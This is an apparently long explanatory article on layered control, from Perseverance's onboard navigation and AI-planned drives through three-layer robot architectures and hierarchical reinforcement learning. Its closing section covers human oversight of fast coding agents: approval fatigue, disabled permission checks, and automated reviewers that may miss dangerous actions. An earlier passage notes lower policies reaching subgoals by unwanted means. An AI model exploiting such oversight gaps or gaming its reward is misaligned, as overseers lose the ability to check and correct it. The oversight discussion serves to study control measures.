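The program runs on a fast commercial processor that Perseverance originally carried to communicate with its helicopter, Ingenuity. Radiation-hardened computers are too slow for the task, but this processor's memory has developed faults. The rover therefore repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if the results agree. In the first operational use, on 2 February 2026, the first attempt failed because of a memory problem. The next two gave identical results, and the rover updated its position.

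Perseverance no longer has to stop for a day to find out where it is, so position errors no longer limit how far it can drive without contacting Earth. JPL calls that distance potentially unlimited, but daylight still limits each drive, and people still have to mark the sand. The positioning program also needs an onboard orbital map, and the one it used in February covered roughly a square kilometre. By October 2026, the rover's newest software could check its position in the middle of a drive.

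### Two drives planned by an AI model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed waypoints chosen by a generative AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that JPL engineers used Anthropic's Claude models, which can analyse images as well as text. The model received orbital pictures and slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

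Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The stated purpose was to confirm that the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Compatibility does not show that the route was good, and JPL gives no comparison with a route planned by humans.

The model took over a task in the slowest layer, where engineers had time to check its work before the rover moved. The onboard loops still steered. An animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating candidate paths on the way to a waypoint, as it does when people have planned the route. If the model had overlooked a boulder, the onboard navigation would probably have found a way around it or stopped. Sand is harder to guard against, because the onboard software doesn't recognize it in advance and reacts only once the wheels slip. Spotting sand ripples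 in orbital images was therefore one of the most important parts of the model's planning, and two successful drives give little evidence of how often it would miss one.

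## Three-layer robot architectures

Perseverance can wait overnight for its next plan because almost nothing around it moves. A robot that delivers parcels in an office building has less time, since people walk in front of it and close doors while its software is calculating a route. Around 1990, at least three groups of robotics researchers independently developed similar designs for such robots, with a fast controller, a slow planner and a third layer between them.

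### Plans that went out of date

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the sense-plan-act method, which dominated until about 1985. A robot built a model of its surroundings from sensor readings, searched the model for a sequence of steps that would reach the goal, and carried them out in order. The search was slow, so the surroundings could change before it finished. If a step turned out differently than planned, the robot carried out the remaining steps anyway, often in the wrong place. Gat mentions researchers who had to chase their robots after a wrong turn to press the emergency stop.

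In 1986 Rodney Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture, which does not use plans. Small programs connect the sensors almost directly to the motors, and each handles one job, such as avoiding collisions. A higher program influences a lower one by replacing a signal inside it. These robots moved quickly around the laboratory but had difficulty with longer tasks. The most ambitious of them, Herbert, looked for soda cans in offices. Gat, who had designed a competing architecture and so was not a neutral judge, writes that there is no record of Herbert ever completing the whole task without a mistake. He cites a 1991 complaint by Hartley and Pipitone that even a small change to a low-level program could force them to redesign the whole controller, because the higher programs interfered with the internal workings of the lower ones.

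Tooth, a small robot from 1989 that collected foam coffee cups, kept the layers, but its upper layer gave the lower one inputs instead of overriding its results, much as the upper loop in a cascade adjusts a setpoint. Tooth worked reliably over dozens of trials, but changing its task required rewriting its program.

### Three layers and what they store

Gat distinguishes the layers by their memory. The controller stores little or nothing, the sequencer stores what has happened, and the deliberator uses predictions about the future.

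The controller runs feedback loops for simple behaviours, such as following a wall. It relies on current sensor readings because stored facts can become false, and anything it does store should expire soon. Gat's robot Alfred, for example, followed walls by sonar, which can miss a smooth wall when the sound bounces off at an angle. When that happened, the controller steered by the heading from its last valid reading, and the robot stopped if it travelled two metres without another valid reading.

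The sequencer selects which behaviours run and supplies their parameters, such as a heading. It records what the robot has tried and has alternatives ready for steps that fail, but it doesn't search ahead. It also has information about the task, which can change how a measurement should be interpreted. *Lessons Learned from Implemented Software Architectures for Physical Agents* (1995) gives the example of a short reading on a forward sensor, which may come from an obstacle or from the ticket counter the robot is trying to reach.

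The deliberator does the slow calculations, mostly planning. It runs in parallel with the other two layers, so the robot may switch behaviours several times before a result arrives. Whether a calculation counts as slow depends on how quickly the surroundings change. Gat notes that a fast enough planner could be part of the controller, but that nobody had managed to build one for realistic environments.

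Bonasso, Firby and colleagues (1997), in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, give cycle times for 3T, a three-layer architecture they used on several robots. The controller's cycle takes milliseconds, the sequencer's tenths of a second, and the planner's seconds to tens of seconds. They also divide work among the layers by the amount of data involved. Camera images stay in the controller, while the sequencer mainly sends commands to switch behaviours on or off and receives signals that an event has occurred.

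Those signals have to include failures. Gat advises accepting that behaviours will fail, but designing them to detect almost every failure. Suppose the sequencer has three independent methods for a step, and each fails 20% of the time. If the methods detect all their failures and the sequencer tries the next method after each one, the step fails 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If each method misses a tenth of its failures, the step fails 3% of the time, and in most of those cases the sequencer continues as if the step had succeeded.

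### A parcel and a closed door

A hypothetical delivery shows how the layers divide the work. A robot leaves the mail room at 10:00 with a parcel that must reach an office by 10:10. It drives at 0.5 m/s. The deliberator has searched the map and chosen a 90 m route, which should take 3 minutes and passes through a door after 30 m.

The sequencer starts with the first step, following the right-hand wall to the door. The controller corrects the steering many times a second and takes the robot around a cleaner's trolley without involving the other layers.

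At 10:01 the robot reaches the door, which is closed. The controller, which cannot distinguish a door from a person standing still, detects a surface ahead, stops the robot and signals to the sequencer that the way is blocked.

The sequencer runs its routine responses. It waits 10 seconds in case the obstacle is a person, turns the robot a little to each side to look for a gap, and plays a recorded request to open the door. By 10:01:30 nothing has changed, so the sequencer records that the door is closed and reports that the step has failed. A purely reactive robot keeps no such record and might turn away and then return to the same door.

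The deliberator marks the door as closed on its map and searches again for 10 seconds while the robot stands still. The best detour is 180 m and takes 6 minutes, so the robot will arrive at 10:07:40. If the best detour were 300 m, the robot would arrive at 10:11:40, and the deliberator would cancel the delivery and send it back. Bonasso and colleagues describe a robot at the research organisation MITRE that worked this way. When it found a hallway or doorway blocked, its planner looked for another route and checked the deadlines. If the detour was too long, the robot returned to report failure.

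Many tasks don't need the third layer. At a 1993 robot contest, a robot named Alfred had to escape from a furnished office whose exit could be in any of three places. Its sequencer tried each place in turn, with a time limit, and Alfred came second without any planning. Chip, a robot at the University of Chicago, picked up hundreds of pieces of trash with only a controller and a sequencer.

Alfred's other event did need the deliberator. The robot had a map of a maze but not its starting position, and it had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. It followed a wall and recorded each turn until the deliberator found that the turns matched only one place on the map. Alfred was the only robot to complete the task, although it couldn't detect a coffeepot and people had to tell it when one was near. Gat reports that one person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

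### Orders or advice from the planner

The best-known sequencer is James Firby's system of reactive action packages, or RAPs. A RAP describes one task and lists several methods for doing it, along with the circumstances in which each applies. For example, to attach itself to a spacecraft, a robot uses a magnet if the hull contains iron and a gripper if it doesn't. If one method fails, the system tries another. In Firby's full architecture, the planner directs the sequencer by placing tasks in its queue.

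3T works in the same direction. Its planner puts each step on the sequencer's agenda and monitors the result, while the sequencer chooses the method. Bonasso and colleagues tested 3T on a simulated repair robot for a space station. When an attachment point failed, the sequencer picked another from a list. If the new position also gave good access to the next item, the planner removed the next move from the plan. If an arm failed, the sequencer used the other arm and the planner reassigned later tasks. After enough failures, the planner abandoned the plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

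ATLANTIS, Gat's own architecture, reverses the direction of control. The sequencer starts the deliberator, can stop it before it finishes, and treats its results as advice (Gat, 1992, *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*). In one experiment, a Mars rover prototype called Robbie had to reach three goals on unknown ground. It planned to visit B, then A, then C. On the way to A, new obstacle data showed that C would be easier to reach next, so the deliberator advised going to C first, and the sequencer followed this advice. The run covered only about 40 m, but in simulation a similar system covered more than 30 km in over 20 hours.

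Gat argues that an advisory planner can't slow the robot's reactions, and that the other two layers can control a robot without a planner. These are only partly advantages over 3T, which also runs its layers in parallel and had no planner on several of its robots. The more important difference is that the ATLANTIS programmer must anticipate when a plan will be needed and build the conditions for starting the planner into the sequencer. A planner that monitors everything can improve the plan without a request, as the one for the space station did.

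A system can also combine the two approaches. RAPs can call slow calculations to get specific answers, and the ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and carry it out. Gat's example of the second arrangement was software for a spacecraft.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, and in May 1999 it let a program called Remote Agent operate the spacecraft. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) explains that operators sent the program goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of timed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. The Executive, which served as the sequencer, broke the tasks down into commands for the ordinary flight software. A third program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to diagnose faults.

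The planner needed 50 to 90 minutes to make each plan, so Remote Agent also needed a faster way to deal with faults. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* (1999) gives the example of a camera that doesn't respond. The Executive first tries a quick remedy, such as turning the camera off and on. If this fails, it requests a new plan. If the problem is too serious for that, the software waits for help from Earth. While the planner works on a replacement, the Executive keeps the spacecraft in a safe standby mode, so a 90-minute wait is acceptable.

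Because the planner could produce sequences that nobody had tested, the team had to choose its tests carefully. The team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. In the two-day flight scenario, Remote Agent might have to replan at any of 172,800 seconds. The team selected 88 cases around the times when the plan's structure would change, and found two new bugs. It also found that the planner would fail to produce a plan at about 0.5% of the possible start times, and prepared a procedure for that case.

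The experiment began on the morning of 17 May. As a test, the software simulated a camera switch that was stuck on. The Executive couldn't turn the camera off as planned, so it requested a new plan, and the planner produced one that left the camera on.

Around 7 a.m. the next day, engineers noticed that Remote Agent had not told the ion engine to stop when it should have. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) traces this to a bug in the Executive that left two parallel processes each waiting for a signal from the other. This could happen only if the processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, which had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The spacecraft was in no danger. The engineers sent commands to find out more, then stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives complete.

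The fault was in the middle layer, which normally reports problems to the planner. Remote Agent otherwise appeared healthy, and people on the ground noticed the fault only because they knew when the engine should have stopped.

The team quickly wrote a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, they accepted a new six-hour scenario that the team designed and tested overnight. The scenario ran on 21 May with the bug still on board. In the last simulated fault, described in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a thruster was stuck off, and Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

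An unplanned fault also occurred during this run. A message about the state of the ion engine got lost, and Remote Agent's estimate of that state was wrong from then on, though the error turned out to be harmless. Bernard and colleagues write that repeating the values periodically would have prevented the error. This is the same precaution as setting a maximum interval between checks in event-triggered control.

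Remote Agent met all of its validation objectives, most of which were to demonstrate abilities such as replanning after a failure. The two runs together lasted little more than a day, and two unplanned software faults occurred in that time. The experiment therefore showed that the approach could work but gave little evidence of its long-term reliability. Most autonomous space systems, in both European and NASA studies, have nevertheless used three layers, according to ERGO's *European Robotic Goal-Oriented Autonomous Controller*.

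### Seven levels in 4D/RCS

*4D/RCS*, by Albus, Huang and colleagues, describes a hierarchy with more levels that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for unmanned vehicles. Commands go down through the levels, and status reports and sensor information go up. In its military version, the hierarchy extends from single actuators to a battalion.

| Level | What it coordinates | How far ahead it plans |
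|---|---|---|
| Servo | Individual actuators | 0.05 seconds |
| Primitive | Groups of actuators that move together | 0.5 seconds |
| Subsystem | One subsystem, including tasks such as avoiding obstacles | 5 seconds |
| Vehicle | All subsystems of one vehicle | 50 seconds |
| Section | A few vehicles | 10 minutes |
| Platoon | Several sections | 2 hours |
| Battalion | The whole force | 24 hours |

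Each level plans 10 to 12 times as far ahead as the one below it and can replan correspondingly less often. Over six steps, the planning horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 million. The same compounding limits how many loops a cascade can have. The table lists planning horizons rather than closed-loop time constants, so it doesn't show how quickly each level responds.

4D/RCS also differs from the three-layer pattern in that every level has its own sensing, world model and planner, whereas Gat's three layers use different kinds of software.

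### Slow vision-language models and fast motor models

The section *Hierarchical Control* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* compares the layers of a controller to Daniel Kahneman's two modes of human thought, the fast, automatic System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. In 2025 some robot developers adopted these names for a pair of neural networks. System 2 is a vision-language model that interprets camera images and written instructions, and System 1 is a smaller network that produces the movements.

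Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, announced its Helix model in February 2025. By Figure's account, Helix has a slow network that runs 7 to 9 times a second and a fast one that runs 200 times a second, or about 25 times as often. The slow network passes down a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learn together in training. The fast network also receives the camera images directly, so it can respond to a slipping object before the slow network's next update. Figure trained Helix with the same delay between the two networks that occurs on the robot, to prepare the fast one for late information.

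NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a slow network that runs 10 times a second and a fast one that produces movements at 120 times a second. Here too, learned numbers pass between them. The fast network receives visual information only through the slow one, so it can't respond to something new in the picture more than about 10 times a second.

Google's Gemini Robotics, also from March 2025, ran its large network on remote servers and a small one on the robot. Google reported a control rate of 50 commands a second and a delay of about 0.25 seconds between a camera image and the movements based on it, so the robot carried out about 12 commands before it could respond to a change in what it saw.

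Later versions added layers. In September 2025, Google introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5, in which a separate reasoning model plans a task and sends each step to the motor model in ordinary language. The reasoning model resembles Gat's deliberator, and a person can read its instructions, unlike a list of learned numbers. In January 2026, Figure's Helix 02 added a third network below the other two that runs 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

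Both these rates and the best-known success figures come from the developers. In NVIDIA's tests on a humanoid robot, GR00T N1 completed about 77% of attempts, compared with 46% for an earlier type of motor network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two speeds, because GR00T N1 was also larger and was trained on far more data. NVIDIA released the model's weights, so other laboratories can repeat such tests. Figure and Google did not release theirs at launch, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' demonstrations.

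## Feudal and goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

Gat and his contemporaries wrote every layer of their robots' control software by hand, including the alternative methods for each step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is an attempt to train the layers instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

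Long tasks are hard to learn with reinforcement learning because the reward may arrive only after hundreds of actions, and it is unclear which of them led to it. In a hierarchy, an upper policy makes fewer decisions, each of which sets a task for a lower policy.

### Rewards for obedience

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton modelled such a hierarchy on a feudal estate. They repeatedly divided a maze into quarters, down to single squares. Each region had a manager, a small learning program that could order the level below to move to a neighbouring region or to search for the goal within the current one. Only the lowest level, the workers, actually moved through the maze.

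The first principle of feudal reinforcement learning is reward hiding: a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was a good one. A worker told to go east is rewarded for going east even if the goal is elsewhere, and gets nothing for going north even if it finds the goal there. The lower levels can therefore learn to carry out orders before the system has ever reached the goal.

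The second principle, information hiding, limits what each level receives. A manager needs the position only at the level of detail of its own orders, not the exact square. The level below receives its manager's order but not the order its manager is trying to fulfil. A manager acts again only when the position changes at its own level of detail, so the upper levels are event-triggered.

In a 32 by 32 maze, the feudal system was at first slower than "flat" learning, because it wasted many moves while the lower levels learned to follow orders. Later it reached the goal much faster, since a high-level order could send it straight to a distant region. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had done little to tune the learning settings and advised care in interpreting the results. They also said that the method can be very inefficient, because each level must learn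 to carry out every possible order, including useless ones.

### Actions that last several steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, generalized actions to options, which can last many steps. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. An option for opening a door, for example, can start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

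The upper policy chooses among options as it would among single actions. If an option ends k steps later in state s′, its value is the average of

r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) · r_k + γ^k · V(s′)

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards on the way, V(s′) is the value of the final state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an option that earns nothing on the way but reaches a state worth 1 after five steps has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

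Sutton and colleagues' main example is a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. A planner that considered only single moves extended its accurate values by one cell per round of calculation. With options for walking to a hallway, it had a complete optimal plan after two rounds. The goal in that case was itself a hallway, which favoured these options. Hallway options alone could not reach a goal in the middle of a room, so the planner needed single moves as well. They add that too many options, or badly chosen ones, can slow planning down.

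An option normally runs until its own termination rule ends it. The upper policy can also compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at every step, and switch when choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues prove that this improves on running every option to its end. However, the upper policy then has to evaluate the situation at every step, which gives up part of the advantage of a slow upper layer.

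### One subgoal every c steps

In the four rooms, the researchers supplied the options themselves. Goal-conditioned methods instead use a single lower policy that receives a subgoal as an input and learns to reach whatever subgoal it gets. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe an algorithm of this kind called HIRO. With s as the position of the robot, it works as follows:

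1. Every c steps, the upper policy observes the state and issues a subgoal g, which is a displacement from the current position. A typical value of c is 10.
2. At every step t, the lower policy takes the state and the subgoal and chooses an action.
3. The algorithm updates the displacement so that the target stays in the same place: g_(t+1) = s_t + g_t − s_(t+1).
4. The lower policy receives the reward r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_(t+1)‖, which is minus the distance that remains.
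5. After c steps, the upper policy receives the sum of the task's own rewards over that period, R_t + R_(t+1) + … + R_(t+c−1), and issues the next subgoal.

Both policies learn from stored records of these steps while the robot keeps practising.

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) in a U-shaped corridor and must reach (0, 4), which is 4 m away behind a wall. It moves 1 m per step, c is 4, and the reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A well-trained pair of policies would produce the following run.

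| Start | Subgoal | Lower policy's rewards | Upper policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 m right | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4 m up | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 m left | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 1 |

The upper policy makes three decisions where a flat policy would make twelve. The first subgoal moves the robot away from the target, to a point 5.7 m from it in a straight line, but the lower policy still gets useful feedback at every step. If the upper policy had set a first subgoal 4 m up, the robot would have pushed against the wall. The lower policy would have received a reward of −4 four times, and the upper policy would have received no reward.

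### Why training both levels at once is unstable

Early in training, the lower policy can barely make the robot walk. If the upper policy sets a subgoal 4 m to the right, the robot might move only 1 m in four steps. After more practice, it moves the full 4 m for the same subgoal. Researchers call this non-stationarity because the same decision by the upper policy in the same place now has a different result, although the maze has not changed.

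*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) points to exploration as a second cause. A lower policy adds random variation to its actions to explore, so the same subgoal can produce different results even when the policy stays the same.

Engineers avoid the problem in a cascade by tuning the inner loop first. The equivalent here is to train the lower policy, freeze it and then train the upper one. Nachum and colleagues tried this on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". Freezing worked best on the simplest task, where the ant gathers apples and avoids bombs in open space. On the harder navigation tasks it did worse than joint training, probably because different parts of the route need different movements, which a frozen policy can no longer learn.

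Dayan and Hinton discarded misleading records by letting a manager learn from a move only if every level below had followed its instructions. This is safe but wastes data, especially early in training, when the lower levels rarely follow them.

### Three remedies

In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained only on recent experience, which comes from a lower policy close to the current one. The upper policy, the Manager, sets a goal, which is a direction in an abstract space that it learns from the screen image. Its training ignores the individual moves of the lower policy, the Worker. Training turns the goal toward the direction in which the state moved over the next ten steps if the total reward after the decision is higher than the Manager's estimate, and away from it if the reward is lower. This makes sense as long as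 the Worker learns to follow the Manager's directions, which it is rewarded for doing.

The best-known result was on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with lethal traps and few rewards. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A flat network with about as many parameters took more than 300 million steps to solve that room and stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. On other games, FeUdal Networks scored seven times as much as the other agents on Frostbite, but flat networks did better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout.

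*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still describes reward hiding, in which only the top level receives the task's reward, as a principle of feudal learning. FeUdal Networks relaxed this principle by giving the Worker the game's reward as well as the reward for following the Manager, and a strictly feudal version did worse.

Training only on recent experience takes many trials, which is a serious drawback for a physical robot. HIRO reuses old records but changes the subgoal in them. For each record, it looks for the subgoal g̃ that would make today's lower policy μ repeat the old actions a_i most closely, by minimizing

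Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖²

over the c steps of the record. It tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the displacement that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that displacement. In the corridor, the early record says that a subgoal of 4 m to the right moved the robot 1 m. Today's policy would behave that way if it were asked for about 1 m, so the record changes to "asked for 1 m, moved 1 m".

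Levy and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), always replaces the subgoal set by the upper policy with the state that the robot actually reached. The upper policy then trains as if the lower policy were already perfect. Singular perturbation theory similarly treats the lower layer as already settled. HAC also applies hindsight to the goals by copying a record and relabeling a state the robot reached as the goal, so that even a failed attempt provides an example of success.

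The two relabelling methods differ when the robot pushes against the wall. HIRO will probably keep a subgoal beyond the wall, since that best explains the pushing, and the upper policy learns that the request fails. HAC changes the record to show that the robot was asked to stay where it was and did so, which removes the evidence of the wall. HAC therefore needs a third technique, subgoal testing, which *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) describes. Subgoal testing penalizes the upper policy for proposing a subgoal that the current lower policy can't reach within the allowed number of attempts.

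In HIRO's tests, the ant reached the end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of attempts, pushed a block out of its way to reach a target in 92%, and crossed a chasm by pushing a block into it in 66%. A flat policy made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues' version of FeUdal Networks also failed on the maze, but they had to build it from the published description because the official code wasn't available. HIRO without relabelling did well overall and fell clearly behind only on the two tasks with blocks, so relabelling explains only part of HIRO's success.

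Levy and colleagues reported that HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, and that three-level hierarchies beat two-level ones in every task they tried. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later compared only the two methods' relabelling, on a U-shaped ant maze. Both kinds of relabelling sped up learning, but HIRO's helped more. These results are compatible, because HAC's other techniques may account for its lead, particularly where rewards are rare.

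### How much of the benefit is exploration

In theory, a flat policy that observes the full state and decides at every step can do as well as any hierarchy. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examines why hierarchies did much better in practice, using four ant tasks that HIRO could learn and flat policies could not.

First they separated two roles of the interval c, which sets both how long each subgoal lasts during practice and how much time each training record covers. For training, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. Longer subgoals during practice helped on three of the four tasks, but the agent made some progress even with a new subgoal at every step.

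They then trained a flat "shadow" agent on data that came 30% from the hierarchical agent and 70% from its own attempts. If subgoals made the task easier to learn, the shadow agent should have performed worse than the hierarchy. When its training added up rewards over several steps, it matched the hierarchy on three tasks and fell slightly short on the maze. Apparently, the flat agent had mostly lacked good experience.

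The last test compared HIRO with two methods that used no hierarchy. One switched at random between a policy that pursued the task and one that pursued random goals, keeping each for several steps. The other switched among five policies that all pursued the task. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that hierarchy helps mainly by making exploration more persistent and purposeful.

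The evidence is good for these tasks, but the researchers acknowledge that other designs and tasks might give different results. They didn't test whether a lower policy trained on one task speeds up learning on the next, which is one of the main reasons to use a hierarchy. The successful flat methods also kept some hierarchical structure because they used several policies, and they performed worse when those policies had to share one network.

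### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

An offline program learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never explores, so better exploration cannot explain any benefit it gets from a hierarchy. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that hierarchical policies substantially improve offline learning in difficult environments as the amount of data grows. In a maze, the best action for a distant goal can depend on the whole layout, while the best action for a nearby subgoal depends mostly on the surroundings and is easier to learn.

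*Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) also states that hierarchical methods perform significantly better than flat ones. It then distils such a hierarchy into a flat policy, which suggests that the hierarchy may matter more during training than afterwards.

Errors also accumulate over long tasks because learning programs estimate the value of one state from their estimate for a later one. For a goal 1,000 steps away, one-step estimates form a chain of 1,000 links. If an upper policy plans 25 steps at a time, its chain has 40 links and the lower policy's has 25. If the lower policy also chooses its actions in blocks of five, its chain has 5. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026) combines subgoals with such blocks and derives a tighter limit on the error than for either alone. The method had the best overall score of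 the methods compared on OGBench, a suite of offline goal-reaching tasks. Its largest gains were on long navigation tasks, such as steering a humanoid through a giant maze.

*Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) criticizes most hierarchies in this setting for producing only one intermediate subgoal, which is too few for a task with many stages. The lower policy doesn't take the final goal into account, so it may choose worse actions. And because each level trains on its own objective, training doesn't use errors at one level to correct the other. All four papers propose or promote particular methods, so their comparisons are less neutral than those in the 2019 study. Together, though, they make it unlikely that exploration is the only benefit of hierarchy.

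Another approach is to look for the hierarchy inside a network already trained to predict sequences, as language models are. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. In a grid world, a simple classifier could identify an agent's current destination from the network's internal activity, although the training data did not include destinations.

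They then froze the network and trained a second network to steer it by modifying its activity at about the middle layer. A switch in the second network determines when to replace the current modification. In the ant version of the task, the switch learned to replace it almost exactly when the expert turned to a new destination, even though those moments were not labelled. In effect, each modification is a subgoal of variable duration.

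The final test required longer sequences of places in new orders, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which kept training the first network through its individual actions, failed because random variation produced a correct sequence only about once in a million attempts. The learning program reached a high success rate when the first network stayed frozen and the program chose modifications instead.

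This only partly supports the exploration argument. A version that had to choose a new modification at every step also succeeded fairly often at the start, but it did not improve within a million attempts. Longer-lasting decisions therefore seem to have helped the program learn from its successes as well as find them. Training both networks together failed here too, with the switch usually changing only once, at the very beginning. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because they built these controlled tasks out of subgoals, and a real task may not divide so neatly.

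### What a subgoal does not guarantee

Options have some theoretical guarantees. If the options are fixed and the planner has correct models of them, its plan will achieve the average reward it calculated, although a plan made of single actions might achieve more. These conditions don't hold in HIRO or FeUdal Networks, where the lower policy changes throughout training, and the evidence for those methods comes from experiments.

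A lower policy may reach every subgoal by unwanted means. In the gathering task, the ant gets a reward of +1 for an apple and −1 for a bomb, but in HIRO only the upper policy receives these rewards. The lower policy's reward depends only on distance to the subgoal, so it isn't penalized for walking over a bomb on the way. The upper policy can learn to place subgoals that lead the ant around bombs, but it can't correct the path until its next decision. The rover at Purgatory had the same weakness, since its wheels completed the commanded rotations while it dug itself in.

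HAC's upper levels can't even learn to avoid such penalties. They receive −1 for every subgoal until they reach the goal, because Levy and colleagues wanted a reward that didn't depend on the lower policy's path. If the lower policy also receives the task's reward, as in FeUdal Networks, it can learn to avoid the bomb, but it can also learn to ignore the subgoal and go after a nearby apple.

The form of the subgoals also limits what the upper policy can specify. If subgoals are positions, it can't specify that a robot should arrive with a cup still upright. Learned subgoals could in principle express more, but they may be useless early in training. When Nachum and colleagues replaced HIRO's positions with a learned representation like the one in FeUdal Networks, success on all three navigation tasks fell to zero. They explain that positions give the lower policy a meaningful reward from the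 first step, before the upper policy has learned anything.

Dayan and Hinton's more serious concern was that a coarse description can make a task impossible to solve. Suppose a manager observes only which quarter of the maze the agent is in, and a barrier divides that quarter. An order to go east works from one side of the barrier and fails from the other, and the manager can't distinguish the two cases however long it trains.

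## How people approve the work of fast AI agents

An AI agent that writes software can run a command, read the result and choose its next command within seconds. Suppose it acts every 5 seconds, or 720 times an hour, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each action. The reviewer can check 120 actions an hour, or one in six, so checking every action at full speed would take six reviewers. If the agent has to wait for a single reviewer's decision each time, each action takes 35 seconds. The agent then completes only about 103 actions an hour, and the reviewer is busy 86% of the time.

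How much this matters depends on how long the agent works alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but by January 2026 about one stretch in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. At one action every 5 seconds, the agent would take 9 actions in 45 seconds and 540 in 45 minutes.

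Most arrangements therefore give the person something other than single actions to judge.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What runs unseen | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Every proposed command | Nothing, in principle | The person approves without reading |
| Approval of a plan, with checkpoints | The plan, then the state of the work at each checkpoint | Everything between checkpoints | The plan is vague, or the agent departs from it |
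| Operating envelope | The limits, and requests to exceed them | Everything within the limits | No limit covers the harm |
| Automated reviewer | Cases that the reviewer passes on | Everything the reviewer allows | The reviewer misses a dangerous action |
| Batch approval | Finished changes, before they take effect | The steps that produced them | The batch is too large to check properly |
| Stopping and later audit | Live progress, and logs afterwards | Everything until somebody looks | The harm comes before the stop |

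### Approving each action

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's default settings originally asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). After enough of these prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

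The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it compared them with. Low stakes can't explain why the refusal rate fell during a session, although people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. With a catch rate of only one in seven, approving each action probably gives much less protection than it appears to.

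By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Approving a plan

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. By the information measure used earlier, a supervisor who approves 97% of the time conveys about 0.19 bits per answer, and one who approves 61% of the time conveys about 0.96. One decision about a plan can therefore steer the agent as much as five ordinary permission prompts. However, some rejections may reflect taste, and Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans people catch.

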